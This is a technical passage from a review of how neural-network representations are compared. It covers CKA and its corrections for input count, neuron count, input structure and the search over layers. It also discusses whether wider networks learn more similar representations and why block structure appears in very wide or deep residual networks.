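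Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, found that sampling too few neurons also lowers CCA. They explain that each principal component of a small sample mixes many components of the full population, so the components of two samples don't align well.

### Does the effect apply to artificial networks?

Neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain region, so unrecorded neurons are an obvious source of error. In an artificial network, researchers usually record the whole layer, so the formula applies only if we treat the layer as a random sample from a much larger set of neurons that training could have produced.

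This is reasonable for a layer with independent random weights, but less certain after training, because neurons in the same layer learn together and may divide the features between them. Two narrow layers that split the features evenly would resemble each other more than two random samples would.

Whether a score is too low also depends on the purpose of the comparison. If two narrow layers score 0.50 because they contain different samples of neurons, they do arrange the inputs differently. The score is too low only as an estimate of how similar the layers would be if they were much wider.

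### Telling the two effects apart

Using more inputs reduces chance agreement but doesn't make up for missing neurons. For two unrelated white layers of 500 neurons, increasing the inputs from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers the chance score from 0.33 to 0.05. For two layers of 500 neurons from the same population with a c of 50, the same increase leaves the score close to 0.91.

Murphy and colleagues found that debiased CKA gives unrelated random layers a score of about zero at any width, and treated it as a solution to comparing layers of different widths. Chun and colleagues replied that the score is independent of width only when the true similarity is zero. Debiasing corrects for the limited number of inputs but not for the limited number of neurons, so two similar but narrow layers still score too low.

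With plain CKA, the two effects can be impossible to separate. If a population has far more directions than the number of inputs, n, its participation ratio on those inputs is close to n, and so is c. The formula 1/(1 + c/d) then gives approximately d/(n + d), which is also the chance score of two unrelated layers.

This helps explain why two similar experiments led to different interpretations. Gröger and colleagues fed the same random inputs through two independent random networks, some of them linear. Plain CKA rose with width, and nothing remained after they corrected for chance, so they called the rise an artefact. Chun and colleagues also simulated two independent sets of random linear neurons that received the same random inputs as each other, but they set the true CKA at 1, because with enough neurons both sets would preserve the same distances between inputs.

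## How can scores be corrected for width, sample size and the search over layers?

Chance agreement makes scores too high and missing neurons make them too low, so they need separate corrections. Researchers also have to allow for similarity that both layers inherit from the inputs, and for the possibility that the best match in a large grid of layers scored highest by luck.

### Leaving out the diagonal

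The chance agreement in CKA comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices, so the simplest correction is to leave the diagonals out. The modified RV coefficient, or RV2, centres the activations, sets both diagonals to zero and then applies the CKA formula. In the four-input example, the overlap falls from 16 to 8, and the score falls from 0.71 to 8/√(16 × 12), or 0.58.

In *The effect of task and training on intermediate representations*, Thompson, Bengio and Schönwiesner (2019) used RV2 to compare 12-layer speech-recognition networks. They trained one network on Dutch, then on English while freezing its layers one by one from the bottom up. As they had predicted, its early layers were more similar to those of a Dutch network than to those of an English one.

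RV2 still has a small positive chance baseline. Every row of a centred Gram matrix sums to zero, so the off-diagonal entries have a negative average in both matrices, and the product of two negative averages is positive. For two white layers of 8,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs, the baseline is about 0.008, compared with 0.89 for plain CKA.

Debiased CKA, which Nguyen and colleagues used for small batches, removes this remainder with an estimator that Song and colleagues derived in 2012. Let K̃ and L̃ be the Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero, uᵢ and vᵢ the sums of their rows, and U and V the sums of all their entries. The estimated overlap is

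[Σ K̃(i, j) L̃(i, j) − 2 Σ uᵢvᵢ/(n − 2) + UV/((n − 1)(n − 2))] / (n(n − 3)).

In the example, every row of K̃ sums to −2 and every row of L̃ to −1. The part in square brackets is 8 − 8 + 32/6, or 5.33. The same calculation gives 10.67 for each layer with itself, so debiased CKA is 5.33/10.67, or 0.50.

The two extra terms have the same effect as adjusting the off-diagonal entries until every row sums to zero again. Every entry then averages zero under random re-pairing, so the chance baseline is exactly zero. The standard deviation of the re-paired scores is √(2/(n(n − 3))), or 0.0014 for 1,000 inputs and 0.014 for 100, and it doesn't depend on width either. Because the average is zero, some scores have to be negative, as with RSA.

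When Murphy and colleagues applied both corrections to their random layers, the scores stayed near zero at every width. On their brain recordings, debiased CKA was zero for shuffled images. With the correct pairing, it was slightly positive for fMRI and about zero for MEG. They preferred debiased CKA because it works with any kernel, while RV2 works only with dot products.

### Correcting for missing neurons

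Debiased CKA still compares each neuron with itself, although it no longer does this for inputs. A layer's overlap with itself is a sum of squares over all pairs of its d neurons, including d pairs that match a neuron with itself. Chun and colleagues leave these out and average over the remaining d(d − 1) pairs. The overlap between two different layers needs no such change because they share no neurons.

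This correction can fail in very narrow layers. Layer B in the example has only one neuron, so there are no pairs left. Layer A's two neurons are uncorrelated, and its corrected overlap with itself is negative, although the true value can't be negative.

The method works well with more neurons. In the earlier test on two sets of electrodes from one brain region, the corrected score was close to the true value of 1 even with few electrodes. Between two monkeys, the corrected score was about 0.6 in the early visual area V1, 0.45 in V4, and 0.3 in the inferior temporal cortex.

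These figures changed how the researchers interpreted a comparison with two image-recognition networks. The networks matched V1 better than they matched the inferior temporal cortex, but the two monkeys also resembled each other less in the later area. Relative to the similarity between monkeys, the networks matched all three areas about equally well, so their lower score in the later area does not necessarily make them poor models of late vision. Without the correction, the scores for the two later areas still depended on the number of electrodes, even when the researchers used all of them.

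The neuron-corrected score estimates how similar two layers would be if they had an unlimited number of neurons, while debiased CKA measures their similarity at their actual width. Gröger and colleagues compared the two scores on simulated layers that shared a signal but had independent noise in each neuron. The neuron-corrected score stayed near 1 at every width, far above debiased CKA, because with unlimited neurons the noise would average out and leave only the shared signal.

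Kang and colleagues take another approach, which corrects the principal components themselves.

1. Assume that the eigenvalues of the full population follow a power law, so that component i has an eigenvalue proportional to i^(−1−δ), and find the δ that best fits the sampled neurons.
2. Use random matrix theory to calculate how much each component of the sample mixes the components of the population.
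3. Search for overlaps between the population components, each from 0 to 1, that would give the measured overlaps after this mixing.

In simulations where the true similarity was 1, this method gave estimates close to 1 from about 20 neurons. It recovers only the largest components because sampling mixes the smaller ones too thoroughly. This matters less for CKA, which depends mostly on the largest components, but the result still relies on the power law being roughly right.

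Kang and colleagues also showed that sampling can reverse a ranking. They simulated a brain and two models of it, one matching its three largest components and the other matching the next three. The second model was more similar to the brain overall, but with only 30 neurons and 200 inputs, the first had the higher SVCCA score because sampling had mixed the smaller components more.

### A distance that can be estimated without bias

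All the corrected versions of CKA are still slightly biased, because CKA has no unbiased estimator. Xiong and colleagues prove this with a simple case. Suppose all the neurons in one layer have the same pattern of activations. Each neuron in the other layer has that pattern with probability p, and an unrelated pattern otherwise. The true CKA is then

p/√(p² + (1 − p)²).

The only information the recorded neurons give about p is how many of them have the first pattern. The average result of any estimator is therefore a polynomial in p. The true CKA isn't a polynomial in p, so no estimator's average can equal it over a whole range of values of p.

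Their alternative is the centred kernel distance (CKD), which subtracts instead of dividing. Its square is the first layer's overlap with itself plus the second layer's overlap with itself, minus twice the overlap between the layers. Each overlap is an average over pairs of inputs and pairs of neurons. The corrections for inputs and neurons described above give an unbiased estimate of each overlap, and combining these estimates by addition and subtraction gives an unbiased estimate of the squared CKD.

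Xiong and colleagues also bound the error. Let ε = 1/n + 1/d₁ + 1/d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of neurons. The variance of the estimated squared distance is at most a constant times

CKD² × ε + ε².

The dimension of the input space doesn't appear in this expression, so complex inputs such as photographs don't require vastly larger samples. The expression also shows why adding inputs without adding neurons eventually stops helping. With 100 neurons per layer, raising the number of inputs from 1,000 to 100,000 lowers ε only from 0.021 to 0.020, whereas keeping 1,000 inputs and raising the number of neurons per layer to 1,000 lowers it to 0.003. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend using about as many inputs as neurons. In trained image networks and monkey recordings, CKD's error followed the predicted pattern, while CKA's varied much less predictably.

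The main drawback of CKD is that it depends on the scale of the activations. In the four-input example, the squared distance without bias correction is 0.5. Doubling layer B's activations raises it to 12.5, but CKA stays at 0.71. A researcher who considers overall scale irrelevant would have to normalise the layers first, and estimating the scale reintroduces bias.

### Removing similarity inherited from the inputs

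Two networks with random weights can get a high score only because both received the same images. If two photographs have similar pixels, they will probably produce similar activations in the early layers of almost any network. Wide layers are especially prone to these high scores because a large set of random neurons preserves the distances between inputs well.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, subtract this shared structure before comparing layers. They compute a Gram matrix K₀ from the raw inputs and replace each layer's matrix K with K − αK₀, where

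α = Σ K(i, j) K₀(i, j) / Σ K₀(i, j)².

This choice of α makes the remaining entries as small as possible, as in ordinary regression. For CKA, they also remove any negative eigenvalues from the result, because a valid Gram matrix has none. The same subtraction works for RSA, with distances in place of dot products.

One demonstration compared the first layers of ResNet-18 networks on 20 images. Two networks with random noise added to their weights had a similarity score of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 for a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version. After the correction, the noisy pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

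A larger test compared a network trained on ImageNet with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers counted how many of the 50 pairs scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. They made the random networks by adding noise to the ImageNet network's weights or shuffling the weights within each layer.

| Block of layers | CKA, noisy weights | Corrected CKA, noisy weights | CKA, shuffled weights | Corrected CKA, shuffled weights |
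|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 7 and 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The correction made a large difference in blocks 3 and 4 but almost none in later blocks. Cui and colleagues had expected similarity mainly in the early blocks, where networks trained on different photographs should learn the same simple features.

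The subtraction can also remove too much. If preserving some of the raw input's structure helps with a task, two networks that have both learned to preserve it will lose part of their similarity score. The corrected score therefore measures only what the layers share beyond the input.

### Calibration by re-pairing inputs

Debiased CKA depends on a formula specific to CKA. Gröger and colleagues instead estimate the effect of chance by shuffling, which works for any score with a known maximum. For a score with a maximum of 1, the procedure is:

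1. Compute the score with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Randomly reorder the inputs of one layer and compute the score again. Repeat this 200 times.
3. Sort all 201 scores from lowest to highest and call the 191st the threshold, τ. This is the 95th percentile.
4. Compute (score − τ)/(1 − τ) for the correct pairing, and replace a negative result with zero.

For white layers, this correction recovers the true CKA almost exactly. The plain score, from the earlier formula, is (d + sn)/(d + n), where s is the true CKA. Subtracting the chance score d/(d + n) leaves sn/(d + n), and dividing by 1 minus the chance score gives s. The threshold is slightly higher than the average chance score, but the difference is tiny with many inputs. The table shows the calculation for a true CKA of 0.25 and 1,000 inputs.

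| Width of both layers | Plain CKA | Threshold | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 8,000 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.25 |

In simulations, Gröger and colleagues likewise found that calibrated and debiased CKA agreed closely. They can differ when there are very few inputs, because calibration gives a positive score only when the real score exceeds the threshold for chance at the chosen significance level. In the four-input example, random re-pairings match the real score of 0.71 so often that the threshold is also 0.71. The calibrated score is therefore 0, while debiased CKA is 0.50.

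If two layers are unrelated, the correct pairing is no different from a random one, so its score is equally likely to land in any of the 201 places in the sorted list. Only ten places are above the threshold, so the false positive rate is at most 10/201, or just under 5%. The rate stayed at or below 5% in simulations across different widths and sample sizes. The method's power (how often it detects a real similarity) rose quickly as the shared signal got stronger. Signals spread over five or ten directions remained detectable at higher noise levels than signals along a single direction.

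Shuffling takes little compute for CKA, RSA and neighbour overlap, because the researcher computes each layer's table once and then only reorders its rows and columns. With 200 re-pairings, linear CKA took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an older graphics card, and neighbour overlap took 52. CCA and Procrustes distance require a new matrix decomposition for each re-pairing. The threshold settled after about 50 re-pairings, but the calibrated scores needed 100 to 200, so Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.

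The guarantee holds only if the inputs are interchangeable. Frames from the same video, for example, resemble each other, so shuffling them individually breaks up groups that exist in the real data. The researcher should shuffle frames only within each video, or swap whole videos.

Calibration also leaves other biases in place. Xiong and colleagues object that a zero point found by resampling doesn't correct for having too few neurons. Similarity inherited from the inputs generally remains too, since re-pairing breaks the link between the two layers and the images they share. Gröger and colleagues found no similarity left after calibration in their simulated random networks, but the inputs were Gaussian noise, which has much less structure than photographs.

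### The search over layers

Researchers often summarise a comparison of two networks by the highest score in the heatmap. This favours deeper networks, because they have more pairs of layers and so more chances of a high score by luck. Comparing two 10-layer networks gives 100 pairs, and comparing two 100-layer networks gives 10,000. If the chance scores were independent and followed a normal distribution, the highest would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average in the first case and 3.9 in the second. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but it still grows with depth.

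Gröger and colleagues confirmed that the highest plain CKA score rises with the number of layers, using pairs of unrelated simulated networks with 2 to 128 layers each. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum didn't solve the problem, because at a 5% false positive rate, about 5 of 100 unrelated layer pairs would exceed their thresholds, and about 500 of 10,000 would.

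The solution is to calibrate the maximum itself. For each of the 200 repetitions, the researcher reorders the inputs in the same way for every layer of the second network, recomputes the whole heatmap and records its highest score. The 95th percentile of these maxima becomes the threshold. With this method, the scores of the unrelated networks no longer rose with depth. The same method works for other summaries, such as the average of the five highest scores. Researchers disagree about how to calibrate a maximum when comparing large models.

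Using the same shuffled order for every layer preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers. Shuffling each layer separately would make the chance scores more independent than they really are, so their maximum would usually be too high and the test would miss real similarities.

### Comparing layers of different width in practice

Suppose a researcher trains two networks with 64 neurons per layer and two with 1,024, and wants to know whether the wider pair is more similar.

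1. Use the same inputs for both pairs, and preferably several thousand of them. Report the number of inputs, the width and the effective dimension of each layer alongside the scores.
2. Compute debiased CKA for corresponding layers, and add neighbour overlap as a check that doesn't depend on exact distances.
3. Re-pair the inputs at least 200 times to see which scores exceed chance, keeping related inputs together. If the result is the best match in a grid, calibrate the maximum.
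4. Draw 64 neurons at random from each of the wide layers and compute debiased CKA again. Repeat this with many random draws and take the average.
5. Run the same comparison on untrained networks of both widths, or subtract the structure of the inputs, to see how much of the similarity comes from training.

The fourth step separates the effect of the number of neurons from the effect of what they have learned. For example, the narrow networks might score 0.60 and the wide ones 0.90. If the wide networks' score falls to about 0.60 when only 64 randomly drawn neurons per layer are used, the number of neurons is enough to explain the difference. If it falls only to 0.80, the number of neurons can't be the whole explanation. The test is imperfect because the 64 neurons in a narrow network's layer learned to work together, while a random draw from a wide layer may include several neurons that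 do the same thing.

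## Do wider networks learn more similar representations?

The earliest experiments suggested that they do. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA to compare networks trained from different random weights, and found that wider networks had more similar representations. A year later, Kornblith and colleagues found the same with CKA, comparing ten networks on the CIFAR-10 test set. As the layers got wider, the CKA between networks approached 1, levelling off at smaller widths in early layers than in later ones.

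Neither result proves that wider networks learn more similar features, because chance agreement and too few neurons can both make scores rise with width. The PWCCA result is more doubtful, since that score rises with width towards its maximum even for unrelated layers.

### What the statistical effects predict

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images. If a layer averages over image positions and has 1,024 channels, its effective dimension is at most 1,024, so the chance baseline is at most about 0.10 and explains little of a score near 1. But a layer that keeps every position separate can have more columns than there are images, and chance could then explain much more of the score. To find out how much, researchers would have to measure each layer's effective dimension at every width or use debiased CKA.

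Having too few neurons could explain even more of the rise. The earlier formula for layers sampled from one population gives two layers of d channels a score of about 1/(1 + c/d), where c is the ratio of noise to signal. Suppose c is 5 in an early layer and 50 in a late one, because the late layer has more kinds of feature to sample.

| Channels | Early layer (c = 5) | Late layer (c = 50) |
|---|---|---|
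| 16 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

These invented values reproduce both findings. The scores approach 1, and the early layer's score levels off first, even though the population of features is the same at every width.

Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks were generally more similar to others of the same width than to the widest network, which doesn't fit this explanation. In the sampling model, a narrow network should resemble a very wide one more than it resembles another narrow one, because the wide network adds almost no noise of its own. With c at 50, two layers of 64 channels score 0.56, but a layer of 64 and a layer of 1,024 score 0.73. Chance agreement should also make the narrow network look more similar to the wide one. Because the measured similarities go the other way, narrow networks seem to share something that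 wide ones lack, which suggests that width also changes what networks learn.

### Agreement before training

Wide networks can have similar representations even before training. One example is an untrained layer in which each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, with random Gaussian weights of variance 1, and replaces negative results with zero. For two perpendicular inputs of length 1, the product of a neuron's two activations averages 1/(2π), or 0.159, over all possible weights. The Gram matrix entry for these inputs, divided by the width d, is the average of this product over the layer's neurons. It is therefore close to 0.159, with a typical error of 0.047 for 100 neurons and 0.005 for 10,000.

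As an untrained layer gets wider, the Gram matrix entry for each pair of inputs approaches a fixed limit that depends only on the inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes increasing width as averaging over more random features. Two very wide untrained layers therefore have nearly the same Gram matrix, and their CKA is close to 1.

A high similarity score between two trained wide networks could come from their random initialization. Initialization can't fully explain the results of Kornblith and colleagues, whose trained networks resembled each other much more than they resembled untrained ones. Whether training preserves the initial agreement or replaces it with new agreement depends on how the researcher scales the weights and learning rates with width.

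### Two ways to scale up a network

Consider a network with one hidden layer and one output. Let a(i, p) be the activation of neuron p on input i, and v(p) its output weight, both of ordinary size (about 1). One option is to divide the output by the square root of the width:

output = Σ v(p) a(i, p) / √d.

1. A training step changes each activation in proportion to its effect on the output, v(p)/√d. The change is about 10% at a width of 100 and 1% at a width of 10,000.
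2. These small changes all push the output in the same direction. Together they change it by about Σ v(p)²/d, which is close to 1 at any width, so the network still learns.
3. Each entry of the Gram matrix, divided by d, is an average of products of activations. If every activation changes by about 1/√d, this average can't change by much more than that, so the change disappears as the network gets wider.

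The alternative is to divide the output by d and multiply the learning rate by d. Each activation then changes by about v(p) regardless of width, while the output still changes by about Σ v(p)²/d. The change in the Gram matrix no longer shrinks with width.

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended the second approach to deeper networks. Their maximal update parameterisation (µP) sets the initial weights and learning rates separately for the input, hidden and output layers, so that every layer changes as much as it can without the activations growing without bound. They also proved that, within a broad family of scalings, any stable scaling that lets the network learn has an infinite-width limit in which either the features in the last hidden layer change during training or the network behaves like kernel gradient descent, a fixed-feature method,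 but not both.

CKA does not detect a change that only rotates a layer's activations, but Yang and Hu proved that such a change cannot occur in the infinite-width limit, where features change only if the Gram matrix does too.

The kernel limit takes its name from the tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) computed this kernel for four-layer networks of widths 500 and 10,000, with ten random initializations at each width. The average kernel was nearly the same at both widths, but the kernel varied less between initializations in the wider networks. After 200 training steps, it had grown noticeably in the narrower networks and hardly changed in the wider ones.

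*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that features change even in the infinite-width limit if the changes are added up across a layer. This is compatible with the view that features are static in that limit. If each of d neurons changes by 1/√d, the squared changes add up to about 1, however wide the layer is. But the squared activations add up to about d, so in a wide layer the change is negligible relative to the activations, and CKA depends on this relative change.

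Under µP, the features change during training, but the outcome still doesn't depend on the random initialization. In *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025), the data and training settings fully determine how the Gram matrices of infinitely wide networks change during training. This gives the following CKA scores for infinitely wide networks trained on the same data and compared on a fixed set of inputs.

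| Comparison | Kernel limit | µP limit |
|---|---|---|
| Two untrained networks | 1 | 1 |
| One network before and after training | 1 | Usually below 1 |
| Two trained networks | 1 | 1 |

Comparing two trained networks can't distinguish the kernel limit from the µP limit, although networks learn new features only in the µP limit. Yang and Hu illustrated the difference with word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words. In the kernel limit, the embeddings of American cities and states were essentially random. Under µP, the cities and states separated into two groups, more clearly as width increased.

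*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) reports that under µP, the Gram matrices of networks of width d differ from their infinite-width limit by about 1/√d. CKA depends on the square of this random difference, so its distance from 1 should shrink in proportion to 1/d. The paper adds that the matrices can still be far from their limit when the width is similar to the number of training examples, so larger datasets may require wider networks to get close to it.

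### Tests on trained networks

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues tested whether networks of practical size come close to the µP limit. They trained image and language networks of many widths and compared their losses, predictions and internal representations. The width at which the loss curves nearly stopped changing depended on the task.

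| Dataset | Training | Approximate width needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5M (images) | One pass through 5 million images | 128 |
| ImageNet (images) | Four passes, with heavily altered copies of the images | 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (text) | One pass | 4,000 |

The representations converged too. For residual networks trained on CIFAR-5M, the researchers averaged the Gram matrices over several random initializations and found that the averages were consistent across widths. As width increased, CKA with the widest network rose towards 1. Averaging removes much of the noise from having too few neurons, so it gives a better picture of what networks of each width tend to learn.

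Two other results make it unlikely that the agreement was only statistical or left over from random initialization. First, networks of different widths gave increasingly similar outputs for individual test images, which chance agreement between neurons can't produce. Second, the inputs to the neurons had a Gaussian distribution before training and a clearly different one afterwards, which was also nearly the same at every large width. Vyas and colleagues didn't find this consistency under the kernel scaling.

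Some of the difference between narrow and wide networks came from random initialization, and averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removed that part. But even a large group of narrow networks, once averaged, performed worse than a single wide network. Vyas and colleagues call the remaining gap the bias of narrower width. A shared bias of this kind could explain why Kornblith and colleagues' networks resembled others of their own width more than they resembled the widest network.

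Agreement between networks of different widths weakened with training. On ImageNet and the language tasks, narrow networks matched the wide ones at first and then fell behind, while wider networks agreed for longer. Repeating the data made the gaps larger. When the researchers trained networks with many passes over the same 200,000 images, training errors didn't converge across widths, even at the largest widths tested, although the differences on new images still shrank.

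### Networks with standard scaling

Many networks use standard scaling instead of µP. Their initial weights depend on the width of each layer, but all layers share one learning rate. Yang and Hu showed that this rate must fall as 1/d to keep the outputs stable, and that very wide networks then reach the kernel limit. In practice, however, wide networks with standard scaling do learn features, and their best learning rates often fall only as 1/√d.

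*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) traces this contradiction to the loss function. With squared error, a large output produces a large error signal, which makes the next output even larger until training breaks down. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification and language models, converts the outputs into probabilities between 0 and 1. This keeps the error signal bounded even if the raw outputs keep growing, so training can tolerate a higher learning rate.

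When the learning rate is proportional to 1/√d, where d is the network's width, the hidden layers change by the same amount at every width, but the change in the input layer falls as 1/d. Widening a network from 256 to 16,384 neurons would make the input layer's change 64 times smaller. Haas and colleagues trained simple networks up to that width and language models up to a width of 4,096. In the simple networks, the predicted rates of change were already accurate at a width of about 512. The experiments measured how much layers changed, but not how similar separate runs became.

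Similarity may also level off first in early layers because wide input layers stay close to their random initialization, where all wide layers are alike. Late layers have to become similar through training, which may take more neurons.

Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Does Perfect Fitting Affect Representation Learning?*, trained an image network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, long after it had learned to label every training image correctly. They used CKA to compare each layer with itself at different times in training. The first layer changed less than the others. Late in training, it was more similar to its random initialization than it was when the network performed best on new images. It also resembled untrained layers from other random initializations.

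This return to randomness depended on width. When a fifth of the training labels were wrong, it occurred in networks with the first layer's width set to 52 or 64 channels, but not 32 or 42, even though all of them fitted the training data perfectly. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, made the standard network behave more like a narrower one. These are plain CKA scores, so a change in effective dimension during training could have contributed. Still, the result shows that two wide networks may have similar first-layer representations without having learned the same features.

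Researchers can also change how strongly a network learns features without changing its width. Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, divided the output of µP networks by a constant γ, which they varied from 0.00001 to 100,000. Small values produced kernel behaviour, and large values produced strong feature learning. With well-chosen learning rates and enough training, networks with different large values of γ ended up with similar outputs and representations. Comparing a narrow network with a wide one can therefore be misleading if they also differ in how strongly they learn features.

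### Noise and the amount of training data

The networks compared so far learned from the same data, but Umar and Laio (2026) gave each network its own sample in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*. In their simplest case, the correct answer is a weighted sum of the input features plus random noise, and two linear networks, each with one hidden layer, learn the weights from separate examples.

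Each network ends up with the true weights plus an error caused by the noise in its own data. The true weights are the same for both networks but the errors aren't, so agreement depends on their relative size. Let S be the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the true weights divided by the variance of the noise, and let r be the number of training examples divided by the number of input features. Umar and Laio derive the correlation between the two learned representations:

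- S / (S + 1/(r − 1)) if r is greater than 1
- rS / (S + 1/(1 − r)) if r is less than 1.

| Examples per input feature (r) | Correlation, S = 1 | Correlation, S = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Less noise always improves agreement, but more data can reduce it. Agreement falls to zero when there are exactly as many examples as features. At this point, called the interpolation threshold, the network can only just fit every example, including the noise. The data vary so little in some directions that fitting the noise there requires huge errors in the weights.

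The formula doesn't include the hidden layer's width. In this model, the hidden layer uses only one direction however many neurons it has, so widening it changes nothing. Umar and Laio leave the effect of width in nonlinear networks to future work.

Their experiments with nonlinear networks suggest that width has an indirect effect. With 200 input features and 20 hidden neurons, agreement between separately trained networks was lowest when the number of training examples was close to the number of weights between the input and hidden layers, which is 4,000. A network with 40 hidden neurons has 8,000 such weights, so agreement should be lowest at about 8,000 examples. If the dataset stays at 4,000 examples, widening the layer from 10 to 20 neurons should make the networks less alike, and widening it further should make them more alike again. This prediction is an inference from their result,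 and they didn't vary the width to test it.

The pattern also held for image networks trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10. Umar and Laio measured agreement by how well an input's nearest neighbour in one layer predicts closeness in the other. As with neighbour overlap, extra neurons don't raise this score by chance. Agreement fell as the researchers replaced more labels with random ones, and it was lowest near the interpolation threshold. They also found that networks that predicted equally well could differ in how well their representations agreed.

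### When width leads to agreement

On this evidence, wider networks learn more similar representations when they train on the same data, for a limited time, and with learning rates that keep the features changing at every width. The strongest support comes from the experiments of Vyas and colleagues, because the networks' predictions also agree and the agreement persists after training moves the networks far from their random initialization. Under kernel scaling, wide networks also agree, but only on features they had before training. If each network trains on its own small or noisy dataset, extra width doesn't remove the differences that the datasets cause.

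Very wide networks can also learn different representations when trained on the same data. Nguyen and colleagues compared separate training runs of wide image networks and found some similarity in most layers, but the block structure, a long stretch of layers with nearly identical representations, was highly dissimilar between runs. The infinite-width theorems don't rule this out, because they hold the number of training steps fixed as width grows, whereas a real network has a fixed width and may train for much longer.

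## Why do very wide or deep networks contain blocks of near-identical layers?

Nguyen and colleagues discovered the block structure by comparing the layers of a single network with each other. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, increasing depth and width separately. On CIFAR-10, the deep networks had 32 to 164 layers at the standard width, and the wide ones had 14 to 38 layers with up to ten times the standard number of channels. They trained each design ten times, starting from different random weights. Their similarity heatmaps include every intermediate result, such as the activations before and after each normalisation step, so the heatmap for a 164-layer network has at least 500 rows.

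### When blocks appear

In small networks, the heatmaps had the grid pattern that Kornblith and colleagues had found in residual networks. As the networks got wider or deeper, a large bright square, or block, appeared, mostly in the last two of their three stages. Its size and position varied between training runs, but every run of the large networks had one. Wide networks without skip connections had blocks too, so skip connections can't be the only cause.

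Whether blocks appeared depended more on the network's size relative to its training data than on its absolute size. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the same architectures on fewer images, blocks appeared in narrower and shallower networks that had none when trained on more images. On CIFAR-100, which has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, deep networks needed more layers before a block appeared. Both results suggest that blocks come from spare capacity, and that extra width is only one way to create it.

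### Equal accuracy, different errors

Wide and deep networks both develop blocks, but they make different mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues trained 200 networks with 62 layers at the standard width and 200 with 14 layers at double width. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.09% for the deep design and 94.08% for the wide one. The researchers then measured how many of 100 networks of each design classified each image correctly. These counts differed much more between the two designs than between two sets of 100 networks of the same design.

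*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* compared two versions of a 50-layer ImageNet network, changing only the third stage, which was 2.8 times as wide in one version and almost three times as deep in the other. Overall accuracy was 77.97% for the wide version and 78.00% for the deep one, but accuracy differed significantly on 419 of the 1,000 classes. Chance alone would produce about 50 such differences.

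The wide version was slightly more accurate on scenes (74.9% against 74.6% on 68 classes of structures and geological formations), and the deep version was slightly more accurate on consumer goods (72.4% against 72.1% on 62 classes). Both scored 81.6% on 118 classes of dog. Differences between classes explained only 11% of the variation in the differences between the two versions' accuracy on individual images, and the experiment didn't test whether blocks contributed to these differences.

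### One component passed from layer to layer

The eigenvalue formula for CKA shows that two layers can score close to 1 even when most of their principal components are unrelated. Suppose that the first principal component explains half of the variance in each layer, and fifty others explain 1% each. If the first components match perfectly and the rest are unrelated, CKA is 50²/(50² + 50 × 1²), or about 0.98.

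Nguyen and colleagues found that the layers inside a block had a dominant component of this kind and passed it from one layer to the next. A heatmap of the squared correlations between the layers' first components looked much like the CKA heatmap. Removing the first component from every layer nearly eliminated the blocks. In networks without blocks, the first component accounted for much less of the variation, and removing it changed little.

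The layers in a block still apply nonlinear transformations to their inputs, since their neurons set negative values to zero about as often as neurons elsewhere in the network.

However, these transformations did little to help with the task. The accuracy of linear probes rose steadily from layer to layer in networks without blocks, but barely improved inside a block. The researchers also deleted residual units (the groups of layers that a skip connection bypasses) one by one from the end of each stage, leaving the skip connections in place. Deleting units from the middle stage had little effect on accuracy in networks with a block, but reduced it more in networks without one.

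### A few inputs with very large activations

Redundant layers don't explain why the shared component differs so much between training runs. To find the images responsible, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, measured how far each test image lay along the first component. Most images had small values, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median.

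The same images were dominant at layers 250 and 500 of a 164-layer network, and these images looked alike. They had blue backgrounds in one run and white backgrounds in another. In networks trained on images of tissue samples, the dominant images had a pink background or large dark spots. Each network had picked up a real and simple property of the dataset, but the property varied from run to run.

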